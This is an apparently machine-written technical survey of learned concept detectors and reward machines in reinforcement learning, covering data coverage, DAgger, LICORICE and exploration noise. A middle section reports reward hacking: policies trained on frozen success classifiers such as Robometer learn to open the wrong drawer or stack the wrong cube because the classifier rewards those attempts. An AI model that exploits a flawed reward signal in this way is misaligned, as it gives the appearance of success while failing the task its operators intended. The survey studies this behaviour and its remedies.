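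More errors are possible in this setting because a wrong detector and a wrong machine can compensate for each other. Some are harmless. If the system calls the door "symbol 3" and its machine uses symbol 3 wherever a door matters, renaming the symbol fixes the error. Other errors can lead to wrong answers on inputs that never occurred in training. Marconato and colleagues describe a task in which a system has to learn whether the sum of two digits is odd, from pairs that are both even, both odd, or odd followed by even. With 0 for even and 1 for odd, the rule "first minus second" fits all of these pairs, but it outputs −1 instead of 1 for an even digit followed by an odd one. A system with the correct rule built in could still swap even and odd, but it would give the right answer for that pair.

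### One detector for many tasks

Training on several tasks at once rules out more mappings, because a mapping has to fit all of them. Suppose the agent starts with "visit the pickaxe and the door", which leaves 54 mappings even with complete data. Adding "visit the pickaxe, then the door" reduces them to 27. Adding the same task with lava forbidden leaves 4, and adding "visit the gem" leaves only the correct one.

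Pannacci and colleagues use this effect by training one policy and one detector across 10,000 tasks, each with its own reward machine. The reward is 1 when the agent completes the task, −1 when it makes completion impossible, and 0 otherwise. They do not shape the reward, because the variety of tasks provides the additional information.

Pannacci and colleagues' main environment is a grid of 7 × 7 cells with five kinds of item (pickaxe, lava, door, apple and egg), each in two cells chosen at random in every run. Umili and colleagues had used a fixed layout, which Pannacci and colleagues argue makes detection trivial, because the detector only has to recognise one image per symbol. The image in the new environment shows the whole grid, shifted so that the agent is in the centre. A fixed layout would give only 49 different images, one for each cell the agent might stand on, while random layouts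 give about 930 trillion, far too many to memorise. The environment therefore provides much of the variety that a single policy would lack. The policy still decides which items the agent steps on, but its choices vary between tasks, because an item that is forbidden in one task can be a target in another.

Pannacci and colleagues store a run to train the detector only if it contains a non-zero reward, or if the detected symbols implied that the task had ended when it had not. In the second case, the detector must have made a mistake. Discarding the other runs saves effort, since they contain little information, but it also means that a state can be missing from the training data even though the agent has visited it.

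In the gridworld, the detector's accuracy reached its final level within 1 million frames, 5% of the full training run. In the second environment, a continuous plane with coloured circular zones, accuracy exceeded 95%. On tasks with nothing to avoid, it stayed below 100% because it is hard to tell from an image whether the agent is just inside or just outside a zone.

In the gridworld, the detector learned faster and more consistently from tasks with a forbidden item than from tasks without one. Pannacci and colleagues attribute this to the penalty. A task without a forbidden item can have up to four sequences of up to five items each, and the agent gets no reward until it has completed all the sequences. Stepping on a forbidden item ends the run immediately with a reward of −1. This penalty also gives more precise information, because the last state shows the forbidden item and none of the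 earlier states do.

The results in the continuous environment fit this explanation. No agent learned the avoidance tasks there, not even those with the true labelling function, yet the detector still exceeded 95% accuracy. The average return was close to zero, so about as many runs ended in failure as in success. The failures presumably gave the detector useful training data.

Pannacci and colleagues do not say which states they used to measure accuracy. Their list of settings includes a validation buffer alongside the training buffer, so the test states probably came from the same policy's runs as the training states. High accuracy on such states does not show how accurate the detector would be under a policy that visits different ones.

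The agents' performance on tasks harder than any in training is a better test. With sequences of 15 items instead of at most 5, the average return in the gridworld was 0.999, the same as with the true labelling function. On longer avoidance tasks it was 0.767, compared with 0.745 with the true function. A poor detector would have lowered these returns, since the new tasks led the agent along new routes. But the layouts came from the same distribution as in training and the items had the same icons, so the results don't show whether the detector would recognise a door that looked different.

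### Inferring labels from another agent's behaviour

An observer can also recover concepts without labels or rewards by watching an agent that already does the task. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) assume that the observer knows how the environment works and the probability that the agent takes each action after each history of states. The observer must infer both the reward machine and the label of every state.

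An agent's behaviour depends on how far it has got with the task. A warehouse robot in a corridor heads for the pickup point if it is empty and for the drop-off point if it is loaded. If the agent's action probabilities in the same state differ after two histories, those histories must lead to different nodes of the machine. Each such pair of histories gives a constraint, and a logic solver searches for all combinations of machine and labels that satisfy every constraint. As with runs and shortcuts, adding constraints can only remove candidates.

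The observed agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(r_t + \lambda\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t, u_t))\big)\Big].$$

Here $u_t$ is the machine's node, $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the action probabilities, which is largest when all actions are equally likely, and $\lambda > 0$ sets the size of the bonus. This objective has exactly one optimal policy, so each combination of machine and labels corresponds to one pattern of behaviour. The policy also gives every action some probability, so its histories cover every part of the grid the agent can reach. Two nodes with the same most likely action can still be distinguished by their action probabilities. A deterministic agent in a deterministic grid would follow one route from each starting cell, and cells off those routes could have any label.

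How long do the histories have to be? Shehab and colleagues prove that a length of

$$l^* = |\mathcal{S}|\, u_{\max}^2$$

is always enough, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states and $u_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the number of nodes. For the proof, imagine the true machine and a candidate running side by side. The state and the two nodes together can have at most $|\mathcal{S}|\,u_{\max}^2$ different values, so a longer history must repeat one of them. Cutting out the loop between the repetitions leaves both machines at the same nodes as before. Any constraint that a long history violates therefore has a shorter version that is violated too.

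For a grid of 16 cells and a machine with four nodes, this length is 256, but a length of 9 was enough in the experiments. In one task, the robot had to go back and forth between a pickup and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone, and the solver returned 12 solutions. In the other, it had to patrol four rooms in order, and the solver returned 36. Within each task, the solutions differed only in the names of nodes and labels, so the method had recovered the correct grouping of cells. The robot sometimes slipped into a neighbouring cell, which made its histories more varied.

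In the patrol task, histories up to length 9 already produced 414 million constraints, so Shehab and colleagues also tried starting with short histories and then asking only about selected longer ones. They chose pairs of histories after which about half of the remaining candidates placed the machine at the same node, so that a pair shown to require different nodes would eliminate about half of the candidates. By length 13, 96.6% of trials had narrowed the 1,152 initial candidates to the 36 correct solutions, with only 292,000 constraints. With randomly chosen pairs, an average of 378 candidates remained at that length.

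In general, the method recovers the machine and labels only up to policy equivalence, so it can't distinguish two labelled machines whose optimal agents behave identically after every history. If the task treats gems and empty cells alike, the observer can't use the agent's behaviour to tell them apart, just as no reward could be used to do so in the tasks of Umili and colleagues. The method also needs exact action probabilities, which an observer would have to estimate in practice. Because it stores a separate label for each cell and doesn't learn what a danger zone looks like, its labels can't be carried over to a new grid.

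## How detector and policy change each other's data

In many systems that train their own detector, the policy is learning at the same time. The policy determines which states the detector trains on. The detector's output then changes the policy, either because the policy uses the detected concepts to choose actions or because the reward depends on them. The changed policy visits different states, which changes the detector's training data again.

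Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, describe how such a loop can get stuck, which they call the "bootstrap problem". Their example is a shopping assistant that finds good deals on Amazon. It collects more data about Amazon's pages, gets better at using them, earns more reward there, and eventually never visits another shop, even if other shops are cheaper. For a concept detector, let $\pi_g$ be the policy that results from training with detector $g$. The loop is stuck at a detector $g^*$ if

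$$g^* \in \arg\min_{g} \sum_s d_{\pi_{g^*}}(s)\, e_g(s),$$

which means that retraining on the data $g^*$ helped to produce gives no reason to change it. The sum covers only states that $\pi_{g^*}$ visits, so $g^*$ can be wrong about any number of other states and still meet the condition.

### False alarms and false promises

Whether the loop corrects a detector's mistake depends on whether the mistake leads the agent toward or away from the state it misclassifies. Suppose the agent in the corridor can see the red tile from the opening of the side passage, and receives the correct label for a tile when it steps on it. If it wants apples and its detector is "red means apple", it walks up the passage, steps on the lava and receives the label "not an apple". One visit corrects the mistake, although that visit may harm the agent.

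Now suppose the red tile is a harmless rug with a large reward on it, but the detector classifies it as lava, so the agent stays in the corridor. The agent can get the label that would correct this false alarm only by stepping on the rug, so the detector can stay wrong for the rest of training.

This asymmetry also distorts accuracy figures. Imagine 100 harmless tiles and 100 lava tiles, and a detector that is wrong about 10 of each. The agent steps only on tiles that the detector classifies as harmless, so it visits 90 harmless tiles and 10 lava tiles. If the detector memorises the label of each visited tile, its accuracy on those tiles soon reaches 100%. But it still classifies 110 tiles as lava, and its only remaining errors are false alarms on the 10 of those that are harmless. Jiang and colleagues note that researchers who study bandits, a simpler kind of decision problem, call this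 "one-sided learning". A bank has the same problem with loans, because it never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid.

An agent can correct a false alarm if it can gather evidence from a distance. Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, describe a robot that has to take coffee to an office without touching an obstacle. Faulty sensors report an obstacle in the cell that contains the coffee, and coffee in a cell that contains an obstacle. A robot that trusted these labels would avoid the coffee and walk into the obstacle. Their algorithm keeps a probability for every concept in every cell and updates it with new sensor readings, including readings of cells the robot isn't in. They prove that the robot eventually learns to complete the task, assuming that each run is long enough to explore the environment well and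 that, from some point on, the estimated labels are more likely right than wrong. A robot that stays away from a cell and can't see it from elsewhere might not meet either condition.

### When the detector supplies the reward

A false positive can lead the agent to visit the state that caused it, but the visit corrects the detector only if the agent receives a true label there. If the reward is the detector's own output, an agent whose detector has learned "red means apple" is rewarded for stepping on red lava as if it had reached an apple, and training makes it step there more often.

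A robot with only a camera often has no source of reward except a learned detector. This is commonly a success classifier, which detects the single concept "the task is done". *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses the logarithm of the classifier's output, $r(s) = \log p_g(\text{success} \mid s)$, as the reward. A failure state that the classifier correctly gives a success probability of 0.01 has a reward of about −4.6, but one that it wrongly gives 0.9 has a reward of about −0.1, so the policy will learn to seek out the second state. Singh and colleagues write that only negative examples covering the entire state space would rule this out.

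These mistakes are common in practice. *Robometer* (2026) reports that an earlier reward model, RoboReward, often gave the maximum score of 5 out of 5 when a robot handled something other than the bowl it was supposed to move. The model introduced in that paper, also called Robometer, has a similar weakness. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained policies on the success probability that Robometer computes from eight video frames of an attempt. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and the simulator recorded whether it succeeded, opened the upper drawer instead, or failed in some other way. The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training changed these rates as follows, in percentage points:

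| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Someone who watched only the success rate would have thought that training with Robometer was going well. Checking the detector's overall accuracy would probably not have revealed the problem either. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but most failures were attempts that made little progress, which are easy to recognise. Successes scored higher than wrong-drawer attempts only 54% of the time.

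Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalises departures from the initial policy $\pi_0$. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies the probability of each attempt $\tau$ by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Take made-up scores of 0.8 for success, 0.75 for the wrong drawer and 0.2 for everything else, with $\beta = 0.5$ and initial shares of 17%, 14% and 69%. The new shares are about 34%, 25% and 41%. Wrong-drawer attempts become more frequent even though they score below successes, because they score far above the failures they replace.

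This explanation needs only data from the initial policy, so Luo and colleagues could test it by making predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block, with a decoy cube nearby. They predicted which of three cube arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube more often after training. Stacks with the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two. The effect also carried over to a physical robot. Over 120 attempts with each type of policy, the initial policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, policies trained on Robometer 24.2%, and policies trained on the simulator's record 10.0%.

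Wrong-drawer attempts already made up 14% of the initial policy's data, so Robometer's poor performance on them was not a failure on unvisited states. Training raised their share to 25%, but Robometer stayed frozen throughout and could not learn from them.

Designers have tried several ways of preventing such exploitation. Luo and colleagues re-rendered the video frames so that every object not named in the instruction appeared in its original position. Moving the upper drawer then earned no reward, and wrong-drawer attempts rose by only 1.9 points. In *PAKT* (2026), the designers record about 1,500 images of success and 3,000 of failure before training the policy. They deliberately include near misses that the classifier might mistake for success, such as a memory module in the wrong slot. They then freeze the classifier, so it protects only against the kinds of mistakes they anticipated.

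Another method, VICE, uses the policy to find states that the classifier mistakes for successes. As *SERL* (2024) describes it, VICE adds every state the policy visits to the classifier's training set as a failure, and retrains the classifier after each round. Some of these states will be mislabeled successes, but the classifier can still score successes higher than failures. If a successful state appears equally often among the user's examples of success and the supposed failures, the best output for it is 1/2, while a state that appears only among the failures gets an output near 0.

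Singh and colleagues add human feedback to this method. At regular intervals, the robot shows a user the state that received the highest probability of success since the last question, and asks whether the task is done. Asking about the states where the classifier was least certain, a standard choice when labels are scarce, worked less well. Failures that the classifier mistakes for successes get high ratings, so asking about the top-rated states finds these errors more directly. With 25 to 75 questions per run, physical robots learned to drape cloth, put books on a shelf and push mugs onto a coaster within one to four hours of practice. The method isn't designed to find successes that the classifier rates as failures, and these could go unlabeled for the whole run.

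### Labelling the states of the current policy

These corrections have a well-studied precedent in imitation learning, where a learner tries to copy an expert's actions. Training on the expert's runs alone leaves the learner without examples of what to do after a mistake, because the expert rarely makes one. (Adding noise to the demonstrations is one way to supply such examples.) Ross and colleagues instead collect states from the learner's own runs with an algorithm called DAgger, for "dataset aggregation":

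1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy trains on the recorded states and actions.
2. The current policy runs, and the algorithm records the states it visits.
3. The expert states which action would have been right in each of these states.
4. The new examples join all earlier ones, and the next policy trains on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the algorithm returns the policy that does best on validation data.

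The expert can take over some steps in early rounds, because a bad first policy may reach states that no later policy would visit. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) still presents DAgger in this form, as ordinary imitation learning with a data-collection loop added.

The benefit shows in how errors grow with the length $T$ of a run. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a run, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let $\pi^*$ be the expert. If a policy $\hat\pi$ chooses the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ on the **expert's** states, then

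$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

The $T^2$ arises because there are $T$ opportunities for a first mistake, each with a probability of at most $\epsilon$. After that mistake the policy may be somewhere the expert never went, where it can fail on all of the up to $T$ remaining steps. Ross and colleagues point out that in some problems the cost really does grow this fast. If $\epsilon$ is instead the error on the policy's **own** states, then

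$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon.$$

Here $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. For $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the first bound allows an extra cost of 10. If the expert can recover from any mistake at a cost of at most 3, the second allows only 0.3. But if one wrong step sends a robot over a cliff, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and then the second bound is no better than the first.

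Ross and colleagues prove that after roughly $uT$ rounds, at least one of DAgger's policies satisfies the second bound up to a constant, where $\epsilon$ is the error of the best single policy on all the collected data. Their proof treats each round as a new problem that an opponent could have chosen, so it holds regardless of why the policy visited the states it did. Part of the argument should therefore apply to concept detectors too. If a detector trains on the labeled states of all earlier policies, then in at least one round it should do nearly as well on the current policy's states as the best single detector does on the pooled data. However, the proof requires a strongly convex loss function, which neural networks don't have, so for them the argument is a reason to try the method but doesn't guarantee the result.

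### LICORICE

LICORICE, by Ye and colleagues, resembles DAgger for concepts, with an annotator in place of the expert. They motivate it with a row of numbered states. A new, random policy stays near the low-numbered states where it starts, so a detector that uses up its labels early learns only the concepts found there. A better policy later reaches higher-numbered states with new concepts. LICORICE therefore divides its label budget equally among several rounds. In each round, the detector $g$ trains on all labels collected so far, then stays frozen while the action network $f$ trains on its outputs.

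The random sample of visited states contains several times as many states as the annotator will label. Consecutive frames of a run are almost identical, so skipping most of them gives a more varied set. The annotator then labels the states on which the separately trained detectors disagree most. For a concept with a fixed list of values, disagreement is the share of detectors that differ from the most common answer. If three out of five detectors output "open" and two output "closed", disagreement is 0.4. For a numerical concept, disagreement is the variance of the predictions.

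Ye and colleagues compared LICORICE with three simpler methods given the same number of labels. One labeled the first states the agent encountered, one chose states by disagreement but used all its labels at the beginning, and one labeled states at random moments. In PixelCartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart and sees only images, LICORICE reached 100% of the reward possible with true concepts, and the best of the other methods reached 36%. In DoorKey, the figures were 99% and 89%. In DynamicObstacles, a gridworld with moving obstacles, all methods did about equally well.

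They also removed one component at a time. Each table cell gives the reward, as a share of the reward possible with true concepts, followed by the concept error. Concept error is the mean squared error in PixelCartPole and the share of wrong predictions in the other environments.

| Environment | Full method | Only one round | No skipping of frames | No choice by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
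| PixelCartPole | 1.00 / 0.02 | 0.53 / 0.08 | 0.97 / 0.03 | 0.91 / 0.02 |
| DoorKey | 0.99 / 0.05 | 0.99 / 0.09 | 0.78 / 0.20 | 0.82 / 0.16 |
| DynamicObstacles | 0.99 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.98 / 0.00 | 0.58 / 0.00 |
| Boxing | 1.00 / 0.05 | 0.98 / 0.14 | 1.00 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.09 |

The version with only one round shows the effect of not updating the detector as the policy changes. In PixelCartPole, the concept error quadrupled and the agent lost almost half its reward. An untrained policy drops the pole quickly, so its runs presumably contain few of the positions and speeds that matter once the agent can balance it. In DynamicObstacles, a single round was enough, probably because the concepts are simple, as Ye and colleagues suggest. In DoorKey and Boxing, the detector made about two or three times as many mistakes but the reward hardly changed, so most of the additional mistakes must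 have been in states or concepts that didn't affect the choice of action.

Without selection by disagreement, the reward in DynamicObstacles fell to 0.58 even though the concept error still rounded to zero. A few errors in critical states could have caused this drop, but so could chance, since each figure is an average of only five training runs.

All of these concept errors come from evaluation runs of the finished agent, so they measure accuracy only on the states that agent visits. Choosing labels by disagreement doesn't extend this accuracy to other states, because the annotator can label only what the policy has visited. In the corridor, "red means apple" and "round means apple" disagree about the lava but agree on every cell the greedy policy enters, so the annotator would never be asked to label the lava.

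### Does a detector need to be right anywhere else?

Results like these support the view that a detector needs to be accurate only in the states the current policy visits. Labels take effort to collect, and labels for states the agent will never visit don't improve its behaviour. Ye and colleagues warn that the concepts in a random policy's data may be quite unlike those a good policy encounters. Singh and colleagues say their goal is "not so much to obtain accurate goal classification everywhere" as to stop the policy from exploiting the classifier. Labelling only the states the current policy visits is sensible when few labels can be collected and one policy will do one task from the same starting points for as long as the system is in use.

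In LICORICE, the policy continues to train after the detector has received its last labels. For complex environments, Ye and colleagues train a new action network from scratch at the end, with a penalty that keeps it close to the previous policy, partly so that the labeled states remain relevant. This restricts the policy to the region where they trust the detector. This approach works while the task stays the same, but the agent may leave that region if it gets a new task or starting point, or if a person overrides a concept during a run.

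False alarms are a more basic problem for this view, because they can keep a policy away from better states without causing any error on the states it visits. The agent that mistakes a rug for lava avoids the rug, so its detector is right everywhere it goes, but it never collects the reward there. DAgger is less exposed to this problem because its data includes the expert's runs, which give the learner examples from at least one good route. An agent that learns by trial and error has no such examples unless it explores.

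### Policies trained on imperfect or frozen detectors

An imperfect detector does more harm in some tasks than in others. Raman and colleagues varied the accuracy of their detectors and measured reward on a scale from 0 to 100. In MiniGrid, a small gridworld, detectors with 95% accuracy were enough for a reward of 93. In CartPole, the reward never exceeded 43 with 85% accuracy, but reached 77 with 95% accuracy and three concepts. In Pong and in a simulation of insulin dosing, even 95% accuracy was not enough for near-optimal results.

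Average accuracy also doesn't show where the errors occur. Raman and colleagues prove that if an opponent could choose the states in which imperfect detectors fail, the policy could do badly however accurate the detectors are on average. The opponent would make the detectors output the same concepts in two states that require very different actions, such as solid floor and the edge of a staircase. No opponent chooses where real detectors fail, but training a policy on reward from the detector has a somewhat similar effect, because it steers the policy towards states where the detector's errors increase that reward.

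Letting the policy take the detector's uncertainty into account can limit the damage. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, consider agents that have a reward machine but can't be sure which symbols are true. In their example, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, and the run ends as soon as the robot reaches the depot. If the robot isn't sure whether it has found gold, it doesn't know which node of the reward machine it is in. They treat the node as a hidden part of the state and train the agent to predict the node instead of each symbol separately.

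Separate symbols can mislead the robot. Suppose the detector gives a cell a 30% chance of containing gold, and the robot digs there five times. If it treats the five attempts as independent, it calculates a chance of $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%, that it now has gold. But the chance is still 30%, because it dug in the same cell each time. A robot that relied on the 83% figure could learn to dig repeatedly in the nearest cell and then go to the depot without any gold.

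A frozen detector can also work well, even as the source of reward. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li and colleagues train a detector once on a fixed set of labeled runs. The agent then learns new tasks from rewards that a reward machine calculates from the detector's output, without seeing the true reward. In their gridworld, the data are 5,000 runs of 100 random steps each. On the task of visiting a red, a green and a blue triangle in that order, these runs scored 0.04 on average, while the trained agent scored a perfect 1.00. When the task was to repeat this sequence as often as possible, the agent completed it 5.36 times on average, compared with 3 times in the best recorded run. In a simulation with drawers and boxes, the agent learned to pick up three boxes in turn, although no recorded run involved deliberately handling more than one.

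The policy therefore behaved very differently from the random actions that produced the data, but the detector remained accurate enough. This is probably because the data covered each concept well, even though it did not cover the tasks well. Every run of the gridworld placed objects in new random positions, so random steps led the agent onto objects of every colour and shape in many places. The detector only has to recognise "red" or "triangle" in the current state, and the reward machine keeps track of the order.

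Li and colleagues also trained a network to predict the rewards of whole tasks directly from the same data, and it did much worse. In the drawer simulation, agents trained on this network's rewards earned high scores from the network but almost none by the true labels. This comparison supports learning separate concepts from broad data, but both environments made detection easier by not using camera images like those that misled Robometer. The gridworld's input specifies the colour and shape in each cell, and the drawer simulation gives the positions of objects as numbers.

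## What random actions add to the training data

An agent that already has a good policy can get some of the variety of Li and colleagues' random runs by occasionally taking a random action. If the agent has some chance of taking every action in every state, it will eventually visit every state it can reach, but this can take a hundred million runs.

### From an infinite coverage ratio to a finite one

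Suppose a policy $\pi$ gives every action at least probability $p_{\min} > 0$ in every state. If a state $s$ is reachable, some policy $\pi'$ has a trajectory that leads there with positive probability. The trajectory's probability is the product of the starting state's probability, the environment's transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. Replacing $\pi'$ with $\pi$ changes only the action probabilities, and none of them becomes zero. So $\pi$ also reaches $s$ with positive probability, as long as its runs are long enough.

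The same argument limits how rare the state can be. By step $t$ the agent has taken $t-1$ actions, and $\pi'$ gives each of them a probability of at most 1. For runs of $T$ steps, therefore,

$$d_\pi^t(s) \;\ge\; p_{\min}^{\,t-1}\, d_{\pi'}^t(s) \qquad\text{and}\qquad C \;\le\; \left(\frac{1}{p_{\min}}\right)^{T-1}.$$

The coverage ratio $C$ was infinite for the greedy policy in the corridor, and any such randomness makes it finite. The randomness adds no data from states the agent cannot reach, such as one with a green apple.

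The simplest random policy is $\varepsilon$-greedy. With probability $\varepsilon$ the agent picks an action uniformly at random, and otherwise it takes the greedy action. With four actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each non-greedy action has probability $0.1/4 = 0.025$ and the greedy action has probability 0.925. For runs of ten steps, the limit on $C$ is $40^9$, or about 260 trillion, which is finite but far too large to give a useful guarantee.

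### How long the corridor agent takes to find the lava

The lava tile is $k$ "up" moves from the opening. Suppose the greedy action inside the passage is to go back down. To reach the lava in one go, the agent then has to pick "up" at random $k$ times in a row, which has probability $0.025^k$. Almost every run passes the opening, so the agent steps on the lava about once in 1,600 runs for $k = 2$, once in 64,000 for $k = 3$, and once in 100 million for $k = 5$. (Detours, such as bumping into a wall and trying again, make the true chances somewhat higher.)

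After 64,000 runs with $k = 3$, the agent still has a 37% chance of never having been on the lava. With $k = 5$, the chance of even one visit in a million runs is about 1%. If a new policy goes straight to the lava in runs of similar length, the coverage ratio for $k = 3$ is about 64,000. A detector that is wrong only on the lava then has an error of about 0.00016% in training and 10% in use.

Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, identify the same weakness. Under $\varepsilon$-greedy, every sequence of $k$ exploratory actions has probability $(\varepsilon/|\mathcal{A}|)^k$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. Raising $\varepsilon$ makes all these sequences more likely but can't favour the useful ones. They measured how long an agent took to reach each cell of an open grid when its greedy policy went straight down from the top. With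 $\varepsilon$ up to 0.5, the agent hardly ever left a narrow band around the greedy path. Even when all its actions were random, it took a long time to reach the bottom corners.

Their remedy is to repeat each random action for a random number of steps $n$, with probability proportional to $1/n^2$. Most repeats are short, but long ones are common enough to matter. In the corridor, a random "up" at the opening continues for at least three steps with probability 24% and for at least five with probability 13%. One lucky choice is then enough to reach the lava:

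| Length of passage | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 2$ | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 100 |
| $k = 3$ | 1 in 64,000 | 1 in 64 million | 1 in 170 |
| $k = 5$ | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 300 |

On 57 Atari games, repeats helped mainly in games where rewards are hard to find, with little or no loss elsewhere. But the method relies on the agent getting further by doing the same thing for longer. If the passage turned a corner after every step, repeats would not help. Dabney and colleagues mention mazes of this kind, as well as agents that run into a wall for thousands of steps. *State-Novelty Guided Action Persistence in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that drawing the length of repeats from a fixed distribution was ineffective in complex tasks, especially those where a robot touches objects.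 Its own method sets the length according to how new the current state is.

### Other ways to vary behaviour

Softmax exploration makes the chance of an action depend on its estimated value $Q(s,a)$:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}.$$

An entropy bonus like the one Shehab and colleagues assumed for their observed agent also leads to a softmax policy, where $\lambda$ is the size of the bonus and $Q$ includes future bonuses. All actions keep a positive probability, but an action whose value is $5\lambda$ below the best is only 0.7% as likely as the best. An $\varepsilon$-greedy agent tries a slightly bad action and a disastrous one equally often, whereas a softmax agent mostly tries the slightly bad one. Softmax exploration is safer, but it makes false alarms harder to correct, because an agent that mistakes a rug for lava will almost never step on the rug.

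Robots usually have continuous actions, such as the force applied at a joint, so designers add noise to the chosen action instead of replacing it: $a_t = \mu(s_t) + \sigma z_t$, with $z_t$ drawn from a normal distribution. If the noise is independent at each step, much of it cancels out. Where an object's position is the sum of all the pushes it has received, 100 random pushes of size 1 typically move it by about 10, while 100 pushes in the same direction move it by 100. *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore recommends time-correlated noise when an agent needs to visit more states. The classic version is Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, which *DEP-RL* (2022) defines as

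$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \theta(\mu - x_t)\,\Delta t + \sigma\,\omega_t.$$

Each value starts from the previous one, moves part of the way back to the mean $\mu$ (here a constant, usually 0), and adds a new random term $\omega_t$. A larger $\theta$ makes it return faster. Coloured noise is a more general family in which the strength of each frequency $f$ is proportional to $1/f^\beta$. The noise is white (uncorrelated) when $\beta = 0$, pink when $\beta = 1$, and close to Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise when $\beta = 2$.

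According to *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Eberhard and colleagues found pink noise best for algorithms that reuse old data, and Hollenstein and colleagues found $\beta = 0.5$ best for algorithms that learn only from the current policy's runs. Both ranked the noise by how well the policy performed. *Colored Noise in PPO* (2023) notes that visiting more states can help or harm policy learning, depending on the task. The best noise for training a detector may well be more correlated than the best noise for training the policy, but neither comparison tested this.

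Changing where runs start can work better than changing the actions. With $k = 3$, the corridor environment has 13 cells, so if each run starts in a random cell, one run in 13 starts on the lava, even with the greedy policy. Random starts can also include states that no policy reaches from the usual start, such as the top left corner of the gridworld from Witty and colleagues. However, the designer must be able to put the agent anywhere, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible with a physical robot.

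Starting each run with a phase of random actions, as the method Explore-Go does in training, gives some of this variety without moving the agent by hand. In the corridor, an agent that acts completely at random takes 84 steps on average to get from the start to the opening, so a phase of ten steps would achieve little. A long phase does much better. If the run ends when the agent reaches either the goal or the lava, it ends on the lava with probability $3/(3+k)$, because the goal is 3 cells from the opening and the lava is $k$ cells from it. This probability is one half for $k = 3$ and three eighths for $k = 5$, and such runs take about 140 and 160 steps on average. The agent reaches the lava so rarely under $\varepsilon$-greedy because the greedy action keeps taking it back to the corridor. Dabney and colleagues found that purely random movement is also slow in larger or more open environments.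 A policy cover (a set of policies that between them reach every reachable state about as often as any policy could) is more reliable there.

### Noise from the environment

A deterministic policy can still produce varied data if the environment is random. Suppose the corridor floor is slippery, and in 10% of steps the agent moves in a random direction whatever action it chose. A greedy agent on this floor visits the lava exactly as often as an $\varepsilon$-greedy agent with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ on a dry floor, so the detector gets the same training data.

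If the designer switches off the policy's noise after training, the agent stops leaving its route, while the floor is still slippery. Noise in the environment therefore affects which states the agent visits both in training and in use, as long as the environment stays the same. But the designer usually can't control this noise, and it may never produce the states that matter. For example, if a door opens only when the agent presses a button that the policy never presses, a slippery floor may never cause the door to open.

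Some environmental noise adds no new states. Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, tested a maze in which the agent sometimes stays where it is, whatever action it takes. A deterministic agent in this maze visits the same cells as it would without the noise, but takes longer. Camera noise also adds no new states. It changes how the visited states look, which may make a detector more robust to blurry images.

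### Noise in demonstrations

In imitation learning, DAgger collects examples of recovering from mistakes by having an expert label the states the learner reaches, which can be tedious for the expert and dangerous for the robot. Another way to get these examples is to disturb the expert's controls during the demonstration, so that the recording shows the expert correcting small errors.

Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, turned this idea into an algorithm:

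1. A supervisor demonstrates the task while the system adds random noise to the controls.
2. A policy trains on the recorded states, with the supervisor's intended actions as labels.
3. The algorithm measures how the policy's actions differ from the supervisor's, and adjusts the noise to resemble these errors in direction and expected final size.
4. The supervisor gives more demonstrations with the new noise, and the policy trains again on all the data.

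They prove that if the error at each step is between 0 and 1, a policy's total error on the demonstrations differs from its total error on its own runs by at most $T\sqrt{D/2}$. Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two distributions over runs differ. With a deterministic supervisor and no noise, $D$ is infinite if the policy makes any mistake, because the supervisor would never take that action. Gaussian noise gives every action a positive probability density, so both $D$ and the coverage ratio become finite.

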